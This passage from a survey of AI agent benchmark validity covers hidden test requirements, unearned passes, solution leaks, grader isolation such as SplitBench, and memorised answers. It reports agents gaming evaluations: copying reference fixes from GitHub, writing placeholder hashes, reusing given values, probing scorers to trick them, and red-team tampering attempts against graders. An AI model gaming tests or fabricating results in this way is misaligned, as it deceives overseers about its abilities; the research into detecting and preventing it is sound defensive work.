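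$$\text{passes from broken tasks} \;\geq\; p - (1 - b) = 0.803 - 0.70 \approx 0.10.$$

At least 10 of the 80.3 points, or about 75 passes, came from broken tasks. That minimum falls to 7.7 points using the agent review's count of broken tasks and rises to 14.4 using the engineers' count. If the model failed any sound tasks, the true figure is higher than the minimum.

This can happen because a broken task may still be possible to pass. Tests that check too little make a task easier, but they can't explain all of these passes. Subtracting every task with such tests still leaves about 4 to 5 points, which must come from tasks whose main fault should have made them harder.

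An agent can meet a hidden requirement by following a convention, by guessing, or by having seen the original fix in training. Zhang and colleagues describe a task in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, whose test requires a specific two-sentence warning that isn't in the bug report. A small model still passed in two of eight attempts. The pass counts in *Relic* imply that GPT-5.5 also passed 23 of the 111 clearly defective pairs of features in CooperBench, since it passed 362 of all 652 pairs and 339 of the 541 without a clear defect.

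Auditors may also be wrong to label some tasks broken. If several agents pass such a task, it may be solvable from the description and the code. A pass is good evidence of this only if the agent hadn't already seen the fix.

### Tracing each check to a source

A builder can look for hidden requirements by listing every fact the grader's checks depend on and identifying where the agent could have learned each one. The table lists these facts and their sources for the tasks discussed so far.

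| Check | Where the agent could learn it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight task: the total is 135 | Two flight records in the database | Fair |
| Flight task: the report's file name | The instruction | Fair |
| pylint: the diagram shows the type | The bug report | Fair |
| pylint: a function named `get_annotation` exists | Nowhere | Hidden requirement |
| sympy: 0 is among the roots | The bug report | Fair |
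| sympy: composite moduli work | Nowhere | Hidden requirement |

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents program game mechanics, accepts a task based on a real project only if the agent could have known what the grader demands. If a fact the grader relies on is in the project's code, the task builder records where. If it is only in the task description, the builder tries to put it back in the project, for example by leaving a similar function in place. The description states the fact, in one plain sentence, only when that isn't possible.

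The audit should check each assertion separately, because one test can contain both fair and unfair demands. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, do this for SWE-Gym. When either model suspected that an assertion might reject a correct fix, each model wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report but differed in the suspected detail, then ran the tests on it. If a model considered its fix reasonable but the tests rejected it, the task counted as faulty unless a later review cleared it.

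Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) were faulty. About half of the faults involved behaviour that the bug report didn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. A task could have several faults.

Running the alternative fix proves that the tests reject it, but not that it is a reasonable reading of the bug report. To check this, two of the paper's authors labelled a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. For 33 of 45 suspected assertions, both agreed that neither the report nor the code settled what the test required. These included all 8 from tasks the small model never solved, but only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. The 55% is therefore probably too high, mainly because of the sometimes-solved tasks. The models were more accurate when they accepted an assertion. Of the 30 they had accepted, one author objected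 to three and the other to one.

Tests that a builder adds later, for instance to catch incomplete work, need the same scrutiny. During construction of *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of backend services, a review agent removed 113 proposed tests, most often because they were based on an overinterpretation of the task, contained unsupported assertions or exposed gaps in the written specification. Yao and colleagues also have a reviewer agent compare each added test with the task instruction. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites SWE-ABS, a project that used the official fixes to generate stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. The project team inspected all 500 tasks by hand and, in 53 of them, had to repair tests that were too closely tied to the fix.

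### Reading failed attempts

Some hidden requirements show up only when an agent does something reasonable and fails. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking first at easy tasks that agents consistently fail, since these may be impossible.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired SWE-Bench Pro using agents' failed attempts at its tasks. They ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task, and a judge read each failed run to decide whether the model or the task was at fault. In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the agent had to use its folder name instead, which in the test was `Sample.app`. Two of the agents reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample", because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending. The instruction didn't mention removing it, and said to preserve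 names exactly apart from surrounding spaces.

This review flagged 54 tasks. An earlier audit, which compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, had found nothing wrong with 39 of them.

An attempt at a task with a faulty test can also fail for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues reran the tests on 864 failed attempts at 29 faulty tasks, leaving out the unfair assertions, and only 268 (31%) passed. The rest still failed another test. These attempts came from a 9-billion-parameter model during training, and a stronger model's failures might well include more correct fixes. Still, an auditor shouldn't count every failure on a faulty task as a success.

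The builder can also test the diagnosis by stating the missing requirement and running the agent again. One SWE-Gym task concerns a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The bug report says that removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise an error, but the test also requires an exact error message. The small model failed all eight attempts, then passed seven of eight after Zhang and colleagues added one sentence giving the message. The average number of passes in eight attempts rose by 2.1 across 154 repaired tasks and didn't change across 92 unrepaired tasks that they measured again.

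### Solving the task without the key

If a capable person can pass the hidden tests after reading only what the agent gets, the task is probably fair. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution, implement each instruction they edited, and they kept the edit only if that implementation passed. This work, including the reviews of flagged tasks, took 23 engineers 404 hours.

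They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. The total of 480 is not comparable with OpenAI's estimate of 30%, because 247 of these tasks had faults in the grading software or environment, and many needed only a change to the grading files. The main fault in 141 tasks was an unstated requirement. Some of these 141 may have been fair, since 94 of the 119 repairs in this group came from a final pass over the whole benchmark rather than from a confirmed complaint.

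After the repairs, at least one system solved each of the 642 remaining tasks, and the best solved 99.4%. Memorised fixes could have contributed to these results. The Mac task is better evidence that the repairs worked. None of the four earlier combinations had solved it, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues report on did once the instruction said to remove the ending.

Stating a hidden requirement can also give away part of the solution. Dan and colleagues removed tasks whose tests checked incidental details of the reference solution, because describing those details would reveal the answer. Zhang and colleagues kept a task whose added sentence had to name the part of the program that the test called. This also revealed where to make the fix, which may explain some of the improvement from zero passes to seven.

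Models can do some of the blind solving more cheaply. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had two models attempt every task description they planned to release, starting from the code as it was before the human change. Together the models solved 78%, which is good evidence that those descriptions contain enough information. Because the remaining 22% could be unfair or just difficult, Cuadron and Gupta checked them for behaviour that the tests required but the text omitted, then rewrote them or kept them as "hard but fair". Three models also had to accept each description after comparing it with the hidden tests.

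Removing faulty tasks can change which system scores higher. On the CooperBench pairs that *Relic*'s own system attempted, it scored 63.0% and a rival team of agents scored 63.5%. Without the clearly defective pairs, *Relic*'s system led by 71.6% to 70.7%. When the ambiguous pairs were also removed, it led by 79.1% to 74.4%. Auditors should therefore decide which tasks to remove without knowing which systems passed them. Ganhotra recommends publishing the unstated requirements that a benchmark's tests depend on, along with a second score on the cleaner tasks.

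### Why reviewers who know the answer can misjudge

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it. In his experiments, people read about a historical conflict that could have ended in several ways. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than those who didn't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

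A task reviewer can make the same mistake. To a reviewer who has read the fix for the pylint task, `get_annotation` looks like the natural name for a function that gets an annotation, so they may conclude that any competent programmer would have chosen it, and approve the test. Hindsight bias should therefore make reviewers miss hidden requirements.

The engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro read the tests and the reference solution before judging each task, so they may have missed some faults. But they saw only tasks that a filter had already flagged, which may have led them to expect faults. None of these audits compared reviewers who knew the solution with reviewers who didn't, so it's unclear which effect was larger.

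Dan and colleagues' results are consistent with hindsight bias. In their earlier audit, a model and then a person reviewed the tasks and could see the tests and reference. Failed attempts later revealed 54 problem tasks, 39 of which the audit had missed. The audit also ran no code, which could explain some of the misses. Using a model as the reviewer may not prevent hindsight bias. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 human biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* and found each bias in at least some of the models.

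A reviewer can avoid much of the problem by reading the task and the surrounding code before opening the tests, and writing down the names, formats and special cases that a solution would need. Any requirement in the tests that isn't on the list needs a source that the agent could have found. This takes less time than solving the whole task, but it won't reveal requirements that only come up while solving it.

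### When ambiguity is fair

One objection to these audits is that real instructions are always incomplete, and a good programmer fills the gaps by reading nearby code. An instruction that spelled out everything would not test this skill. OpenAI therefore gave its investigator agents access to each project's code so that they could separate reasonable ambiguity from missing information. Che and colleagues tell their reviewers that having to read the project to learn a detail is part of the task's design. Meeting the requirements that *OCTAVE* withholds takes the same kind of inference.

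The objection holds when the available evidence points to one answer. If every similar function in a project raises the same type of error for invalid input, an agent that reads the code can work out that a test will require that type from the new function. In the pylint task, the surrounding code could suggest how to name a function, but not that the agent had to create one. Nearby code helps even less with the exact wording of a warning or error message, unless the project already uses that wording elsewhere.

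Some cases remain hard to decide. A bug report for MONAI, a medical imaging library, says that a conversion function wrongly adds a dimension to "a numpy array with 0 dims". The report traces the fault to a function in NumPy, the numerical library that MONAI uses, and demonstrates it with the plain number 2. The hidden test uses both an array and the plain number 5, so a fix that handles only arrays solves the reported problem but fails the test.

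The two models in Zhang and colleagues' audit still gave conflicting answers after they were shown that this fix failed. One answer was that the report covered only arrays, and the other was that the report's example showed plain numbers were affected too. The second seems stronger because the agent had the example, but a careful programmer could still have fixed only arrays. Several blind attempts would help settle the question. If most solvers handle plain numbers without prompting, the requirement is fair. If the results are mixed, the builder can add a sentence saying that plain numbers must work too, unless the benchmark is meant to test whether agents notice such things.

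## Finding passes that were not earned

Hidden requirements make a grader fail good work, but a grader can also pass a run that didn't do the work. This can happen even when the grader has the right answer, because it checks only the final state or too little of it. Such a pass looks like any other success in a table of results, so a builder won't notice it without looking for it.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

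Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and turned the faults they found into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It is based on two definitions. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task exactly when it has the ability that the task targets. It has outcome validity if the grader passes a run exactly when the run completed the task. A score measures ability only if both hold:

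$$\text{ability} \iff \text{task completed} \iff \text{grader passes}.$$

They assessed ten benchmarks in detail and found task validity faults in seven and outcome validity faults in seven. The table shows three of the ten, along with CVE-Bench, which they used as a case study.

| Benchmark | What could earn an undeserved pass | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing when the request is impossible | 38% |
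| WebArena (using websites) | Surrounding the answer with irrelevant text, or replying with nothing when the answer is "N/A" | 1.4% to 5.2% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Code that fails on data of a different shape or memory layout | about 31% |
| CVE-Bench (attacking web applications) | Putting a SLEEP command anywhere in a database query | 32.5% |

The τ-bench figure is the score of an agent that does nothing, so it is the most that an agent could gain from the fault. A GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks and may have earned some of its passes on impossible requests by reading the fare rules and refusing. The KernelBench and CVE-Bench figures come from re-scoring the work of real agents, so they are better evidence of how wrong published scores were.

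In one CVE-Bench attack, the attacker extracts information from a database by sending a query that makes it pause if some condition is true, then timing the reply. The grader only looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database log, so an agent could pass without learning anything. This check apparently explains the 33-point reduction in overestimation that Zhu and colleagues report for CVE-Bench. They found another flaw because agents kept passing one kind of attack, in which they had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The agents were on the same network as the server and could contact it themselves. Blocking this lowered success rates by 10%.

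Besides the empty run, a builder can try other deliberately useless agents to find such flaws. One can return everything it can read, and another can take only the step that the grader checks for. On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that puts the whole database in its reply would score 40%, because some tasks accept any reply that contains the right text.

The two kinds of validity overlap in practice. The paper treats the do-nothing agent as a failure of task validity, but on the checklist's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues give τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity.

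Some of these benchmarks have since changed. Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench as part of their study. Other researchers corrected τ-bench's successor by hand in a version called τ²-verified, and the later τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out that τ³-bench's fixes altered the customers' instructions or the expected actions but left ambiguous clauses in the airline's policy. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, with a workaround allowed in one and refused in the other. Better answer keys alone also don't remove the free passes, because an unchanged database is still the right result when the policy forbids a request.

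### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Test suites for code can also check too little, as some in SWE-Bench Pro do. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that incorrect patches can pass the tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Stricter tests could catch those patches. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used a broader standard, whether the project's maintainers would accept the patch.

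Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks on such old code, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them not to reject a patch for lacking tests of its own.

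Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by this baseline:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{share of tasks with a patch the maintainers would merge}}{0.68}.$$

A model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

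The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and never accept a bad patch. The 68% also comes from a sample of 47, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%. But the gap appears in all three projects and is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

Not every rejected patch was a false pass, however. The maintainers rejected each one mainly because it didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for instance because it ignored the project's style. The first two are failures that the tests missed. But a clumsy patch that fixes the bug has arguably earned its pass, because the benchmark only requires a fix. The 24 points therefore include both the grader's mistakes and a difference between what SWE-bench measures and what a project needs.

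The agents also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and code quality was improving from one Claude model to the next. METR found that maintainers' merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. Among only the models that led at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year and is not statistically significant.

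METR also checked for the reverse error, where tests reject a valid fix. Among 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, it found this error in only one task. This is compatible with the audits that found many unfair tests, because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. And with only 27 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 18%.

### A right final state reached by luck

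Even a comparison of the whole database can't show whether the agent had good grounds for what it did. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and says they made it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking time. If the customer was wrong, the run will fail because the final database will differ from the expected one, but if the customer was right, the run will pass even though the agent never checked.

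Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near miss or latent failure. They built their detector on ToolGuard, an earlier system in which a model translates a company's written policy into code that checks each action. For every change the agent made to the database, their program runs the relevant code, notes which facts it looks up, and searches the agent's earlier calls for the same facts. Let $m$ be a call that changes the database, $Q(m)$ the facts that the policy makes it depend on, $R(q)$ the read-only calls that would reveal fact $q$, and $H(m)$ the calls the agent made before $m$. In a run with the correct final state,

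$$m \text{ is a near miss} \iff R(q) \cap H(m) = \varnothing \ \text{ for some } q \in Q(m).$$

An agent can get the fact from any call that reveals it, but what the customer says doesn't count as a source.

Six models each made 200 runs on the airline tasks of τ²-verified. The near-miss counts and the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Runs that changed the database | Near misses | Share of those runs | Share of all passes |
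|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17 | 17.3% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14 | 14.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 12 | 14.0% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 14 | 12.1% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 8 | 8.6% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 12 | 8.4% | 16% |

The published range of 8% to 17% is a share of the runs that changed the database, although Im cites it as a share of state-changing calls. The runs that changed the database include failed ones, so the last column better shows how much of a benchmark score comes from luck. Qwen2.5-72B looks best by the published measure but is among the worst in the last column, because it made many changes and failed most of its tasks.

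One of the paper's authors labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the detector matched every label. That sample contained only about 28 near misses, and the same sample was used to choose this version of the detector over three others. Search code written by a different model also found all the near misses, but more than half of its flags were false positives.

The most common near miss was changing a flight without confirming that the new one was available. This does no harm if the booking system would refuse an unavailable flight anyway. Failing to check the booking time is more dangerous, because the agent relies entirely on the customer's word. Rabinovich and colleagues give the example of a clinic where patients with Gold membership pay less. When a patient mentioned being a Gold member, almost every model they tried applied the discount without checking the membership.

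A builder can expose skipped checks without inspecting the process by adding a second version of the task in which the customer is wrong. If an agent skips the check in 12% of cancellations and one customer in 20 misremembers the date, it will wrongly cancel about 0.6% of reservations. If every customer in the benchmark is right, the measured rate would be zero. In the second version, an unchecked cancellation leaves the wrong final state, which an ordinary database comparison catches, though Im's judges often passed forbidden changes of this kind.

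### What an integrity checklist catches

When a builder can't write a second version of every task, a judge can look for shortcuts in the trajectory. Aggarwal and colleagues tested their integrity checks on about 3,000 runs by Gemini 3 Flash. The judge flagged 21 of the runs that scored above 75 out of 100, and a manual review confirmed 15 of those flags.

In one of the 15, the agent had to find stolen files on two disk images with Autopsy, a forensics program, and report each file's hash, a string of characters used to identify its contents. The agent investigated properly but then wrote the same placeholder hash for nearly every file, even though the correct hashes were on the screen. It scored 87.5 for completing the task and zero after the integrity check.

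The checks caught no unearned full passes, because CUA-World counts only a perfect score as a pass and all 15 runs with real violations had already lost points on the ordinary checklist. The three flagged runs with perfect scores were false alarms, so applying the rule strictly would have failed three honest runs. The rule helped only with the average score, where a fabricated report would otherwise have kept 87.5 points. A program that compared the reported hashes with the correct ones would also have caught the fabrication.

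The review covered only flagged runs, so nobody knows how many shortcuts the judge missed. The judge gets only the first three screenshots, the last three and every third one in between, so it could easily miss a single terminal command.

In one of the false alarms, the judge mistook failure for cheating. An agent repairing a database never wrote the required report. One integrity item checked whether the agent had really calculated the counts in its report, and the judge marked the item as failed because there was no report. The agent had already lost points on the ordinary checklist for the missing report.

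### Re-grading passes after the fact

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, check passes that a benchmark has already recorded. They leave the original score alone and report four further results beside it:

- whether the benchmark's own grader gives the same result when it runs again on the saved output;
- whether the answer came from a computation or source that the saved record shows;
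- whether the agent's claim of success was true;
- whether the result stays the same over five new runs.

For the second check, a program uses the reference answer to identify the important values in the output. It then searches for each value in the results of commands the agent ran, the files the agent read and the text the agent typed. If a value appears only in typed text, or nowhere, a judge decides whether the task required the agent to compute it. The judge votes three times, and a majority must agree before the run counts as "gamed".

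Sediqin and colleagues applied this to Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and to Terminal-Bench, with five agents on each.

| Checks passed | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None required (all recorded passes) | 84 | 180 |
| Grader run again | 50 | 156 |
| Grader run again, and five new runs | 34 | 90 |
| All four | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The other 77% of passes on Agents' Last Exam may still have been earned. Ten of the 84 failed because their graders couldn't run offline. Another 20 changed category in the new runs, but an agent that succeeds in only three of five runs still succeeded in those three. On Terminal-Bench, instability was the main reason for rejection, affecting 68 of the 180 passes. Such instability is a useful measure of the agents' reliability but weak evidence about whether a particular pass was earned.

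Of the 84 passes, 22 (26%) counted as gamed and 23 became failures when the grader ran again, with some passes in both groups. A changed verdict may mean that the original one was wrong or that the saved output was incomplete. On Terminal-Bench, at most 19 of the 180 passes (11%) failed the tracing check. Its tasks mostly ask for working code or a changed system, so there are fewer answers to copy.

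In one clear case among the 22, GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on a clinical genetics task by reporting a value given in the instruction, although the task required the agent to compute it. In five new runs, it scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0.

Most of the gamed verdicts are weaker evidence, involving values that match the reference but appear in nothing the agent ran or read. Sediqin and colleagues call these values fabricated, but a made-up value rarely matches the reference unless the answer is a simple label or a small count. The agent may instead have worked the value out in reasoning that the record doesn't include, or remembered it from training. A manual review of all 63 gamed verdicts for two of the agents upheld every one. This confirms that the record contains no computation of the values, but it can't rule out that the agent computed them. Sediqin and colleagues accept that the verdict doesn't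 show intent to cheat.

The tracing check is also easy to evade. An agent can usually pass it by printing a made-up number from a short program. In a test that planted the reference answer in honest runs, the check flagged 36 of 38 runs in which no source accounted for the value, but only 2 of 45 in which a script had written it.

### When a shortcut is legitimate

Process checks can punish an agent for finding a better way to the right answer. In one CUA-World task, the agent had to use the Poisson calculator in Epi Info, a program for epidemiologists, to judge whether 8 cases of a disease were unusual where 3.6 were expected. It mistyped 3.6 as 3.1.16, and the program displayed a probability of 0.9999998. The agent ignored this and reported 0.0307893, which is correct:

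$$P(X \geq 8) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{7} \frac{e^{-3.6}\, 3.6^k}{k!} \approx 0.0308.$$

The integrity check gave the agent zero because the number it reported had never appeared in the program. Someone who only wanted the probability would have been satisfied, and the agent was right to distrust the display. But the instruction named the tool, so using it wasn't a hidden requirement, and anyone who checked the report against the screen would have found two different numbers.

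Whether the agent earned its pass depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. If CUA-World measures the ability to operate software, an agent that mistypes a number and works around it has failed at the main thing being tested. So has an agent that couldn't work the script editor in PsychoPy, a program for psychology experiments, and wrote a functionally complete script in the terminal instead. Passing the PsychoPy run would violate task validity, since the agent could succeed without the ability the task targets. If the benchmark claims to measure whether agents get professional work done, both runs deserve most of the credit. Zero seems too harsh for the Epi Info run in either case, because the agent opened the right tool and reported the right result.

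Failing a run for any broken rule would also make scores less informative. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that looks for rule violations in τ²-bench runs, including those with a perfect score. In 128 of 140 runs, Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid, so nearly all of its runs would fail over the format of a message. In 11 instances, an agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator. One of these was $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct.

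An agent should fail for breaking a process rule only if it could have known about the rule and breaking it could produce a wrong result in a similar case. A rule to check the booking time before a cancellation qualifies, because the next customer may be mistaken about the time. A rule to use a calculator to add two prices probably doesn't. The benchmark can record minor violations separately for readers who care about them, as Sediqin and colleagues do with their four checks. In the flight task, the agent should have to read both flight records, because a guessed total would be wrong for any other operator.

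## Keeping the grader's information away from the agent

In the flight task, a correct report shows little about the agent's ability if the agent could read the total in a leftover file or if the total was in its model's training data.

### Leaks during the run

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, calls a leak during the run "solution contamination". The agent solves the task with information that the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the task imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a bug can read the documentation but not the fix that a colleague will write next month. CAISI distinguishes this from training-data contamination because a leak during the run can affect even a benchmark that is newer than the model.

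CAISI describes three common sources of leaked solutions. The version history supplied with a software project may include changes made after the bug report. Benchmark builders also leave files behind. In CAISI's copy of Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, a configuration file accidentally contained a solution, and agents found it. An agent with internet access can also find published walkthroughs or newer versions of the code.

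These leaks reward some agents more than others. The *Background* to CAISI's guidance points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep to the intent of the task. It also cites Scale AI's finding that blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found successful cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's logged runs on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures are lower bounds and come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Dan and colleagues found far more on SWE-Bench Pro, where one frontier model copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. The model still passed only 237 of these tasks after they blocked access to GitHub. The other 114 are 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, enough to reorder a leaderboard. Counting all 351 copied solutions as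 unearned passes would have tripled the estimate, because the model could often solve those tasks without copying. Rerunning tasks with the leak closed therefore measures unearned passes better than searching transcripts for copying does.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends deleting the version history and leftover files, and limiting internet access where the task allows it. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline. For cybersecurity tasks, it allows package installation and access to approved sites, because agents had mostly used the internet for legitimate purposes such as installing software. The benchmark's documentation should state the rules on access. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access when it learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they were running it without, so their scores weren't comparable.

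### Bringing the answers in after the agent stops

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 300 tasks, including office work with email and calendars. It keeps the answers away from the agent by splitting each run into three phases. During setup, the framework starts a fresh container (an isolated software environment) and adds the documents and data the agent needs. It starts any simulated services, such as a mail system, outside the container. While the agent does the task, the framework records its actions and each service logs the requests it receives, and the agent can't reach either set of records. The framework brings in the grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent has stopped.

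This prevents leaks through leftover grading files without depriving the agent of anything it needs. Any benchmark that starts a new container for each run could do the same.

With the outside records, the grader also doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of its work, but a program may need to check those records. Ye and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 Flash judge the transcripts and the grader's complete source code. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grading system caught. Adding the service logs didn't help it find any of the 12.

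Adding the graders to the container only after the agent finishes doesn't hide copies published elsewhere. Ye and colleagues publish all 300 tasks with their graders, and the agent can search the web, so a benchmark like this also needs rules about which sites the agent can visit. The checks also run in the container where the agent worked, so the agent's changes there can affect the results. Dan and colleagues avoid this by applying the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and running the tests there.

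### Separating the agent, the tests and the answers

Grading a coding task often means running code that the agent wrote. Even in a fresh copy, that code usually runs beside test files that contain the expected answers. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a framework for coding tasks that moves the answers elsewhere.

One of their examples comes from a benchmark called DeepSWE. The agent has to extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which selects every second letter, returns `"ace"`. An ordinary test file contains both the expression and the expected result. SplitBench grades the task in five steps:

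1. The agent works in its own environment, which contains only the public task materials.
2. After the agent stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed, within the folders meant for its work, into a fresh copy of the original environment.
3. A trusted program called the Oracle sends the expression to this test environment without the expected result.
4. A small program called an adapter runs the agent's version of the language on the expression and returns the output.
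5. The Oracle, which stays outside, compares the output with `"ace"` and decides whether the agent passes.

The test environment has no network access, and SplitBench starts a new one for each test or group of tests. If the result is just a file, as in the flight task, the Oracle can read it without running any of the agent's code.

SplitBench's design assumes that an agent may know exactly how the grader works. Only the hidden test data and a random seed have to stay secret, and everyone can read the rest of the grader. Some agents do try to learn how they are scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in a July 2026 evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding the scorer so that they could trick it into passing them, rather than by stealing answer keys.

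### What SplitBench's evaluation found

Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert two existing benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 180 of the 202 tasks could be converted. When both graders scored the same files from ordinary attempts, they agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader was wrong because it had counted crashed tests as passed. The agreement rate excludes seven attempts that SplitBench rejected because of an error in two of the conversions. Counting those as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2%.

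To test security, the next experiment had Claude Opus 5.5 try to pass each task without solving it, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with the task's grading code as well. The model never had the hidden data.

| Outcome | General description | Grading code too |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
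| Passed using answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed without the requested feature, by other means | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are encouraging, but the attacker had only one attempt per task at each level and was told not to attack the isolation itself. Most of the unearned passes came from tests that check too little. SplitBench keeps each benchmark's original tests, so it has the same weaknesses, which affected at least 34 of the 180 tasks.

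During conversion, the agents also wrote 429 attempts to tamper with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them. SplitBench accepted none, but this was guaranteed because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected every such attempt. A smaller campaign against the original graders is more informative. It produced 71 unearned passes, and SplitBench rejected 55 of them when it graded the same files. This comparison still favours SplitBench somewhat, because the attacker was targeting the original graders.

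One of the conversion errors was a comment in the Oracle's code that leaked the expected answer. The reviewing agent had approved it. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review every conversion unless the benchmark undergoes a full adversarial test.

### What the separation costs

Converting a task cost a median of about $10 and took just under two hours of agent time. The total cost was about $3,000, not counting later revisions. Grading this way hardly slowed the agents down. Claude Sonnet 5.5's median attempt took 157 seconds, up from 152 under the original system, and GPT 6.1 Sol's took 280, up from 279.

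The larger drawback is that the benchmark loses some kinds of task. Of the 22 tasks that couldn't be converted, 21 were in Terminal-Bench, which lost nearly a quarter of its tasks. Fourteen didn't fit the design, for instance because the agent had to leave a service running or meet a speed target. Many desktop tasks would have the same problem, because their result is the state of a running application. SplitBench could grade the report file in the flight task, but checking whether the agent had altered a record in Aerobridge would be harder.

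Agents also lose access to the model provider's web search and to any site the task doesn't list. Over two runs, GPT 6.1 Sol passed 274 times under SplitBench and 284 times under the original system, while Sonnet 5.5 passed 243 and 241 times. Differences this small could be due to chance.

The separation is also incomplete where full separation was impractical. Some DeepSWE tasks have thousands of regression tests, and 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions still accept the original test program's report on the regression tests. In those conversions, the Oracle judges only the tests of the requested feature.

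### Solutions remembered from training

Isolating containers doesn't help if the model already knows the answer. In February 2026, as part of its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail their replies contained beyond what they had been told. When replies showed strong signs of memorization, another judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed too much.

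All three models reproduced parts of the reference solution for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition that the original programmer added to stop the web framework Django from making an unnecessary database query. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. This is convincing evidence of memorisation in models from three developers, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorised.

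In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models recall benchmark tasks. They revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, without giving it access to the code, and human experts checked its output for correct details it hadn't yet been given. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18% of tasks.

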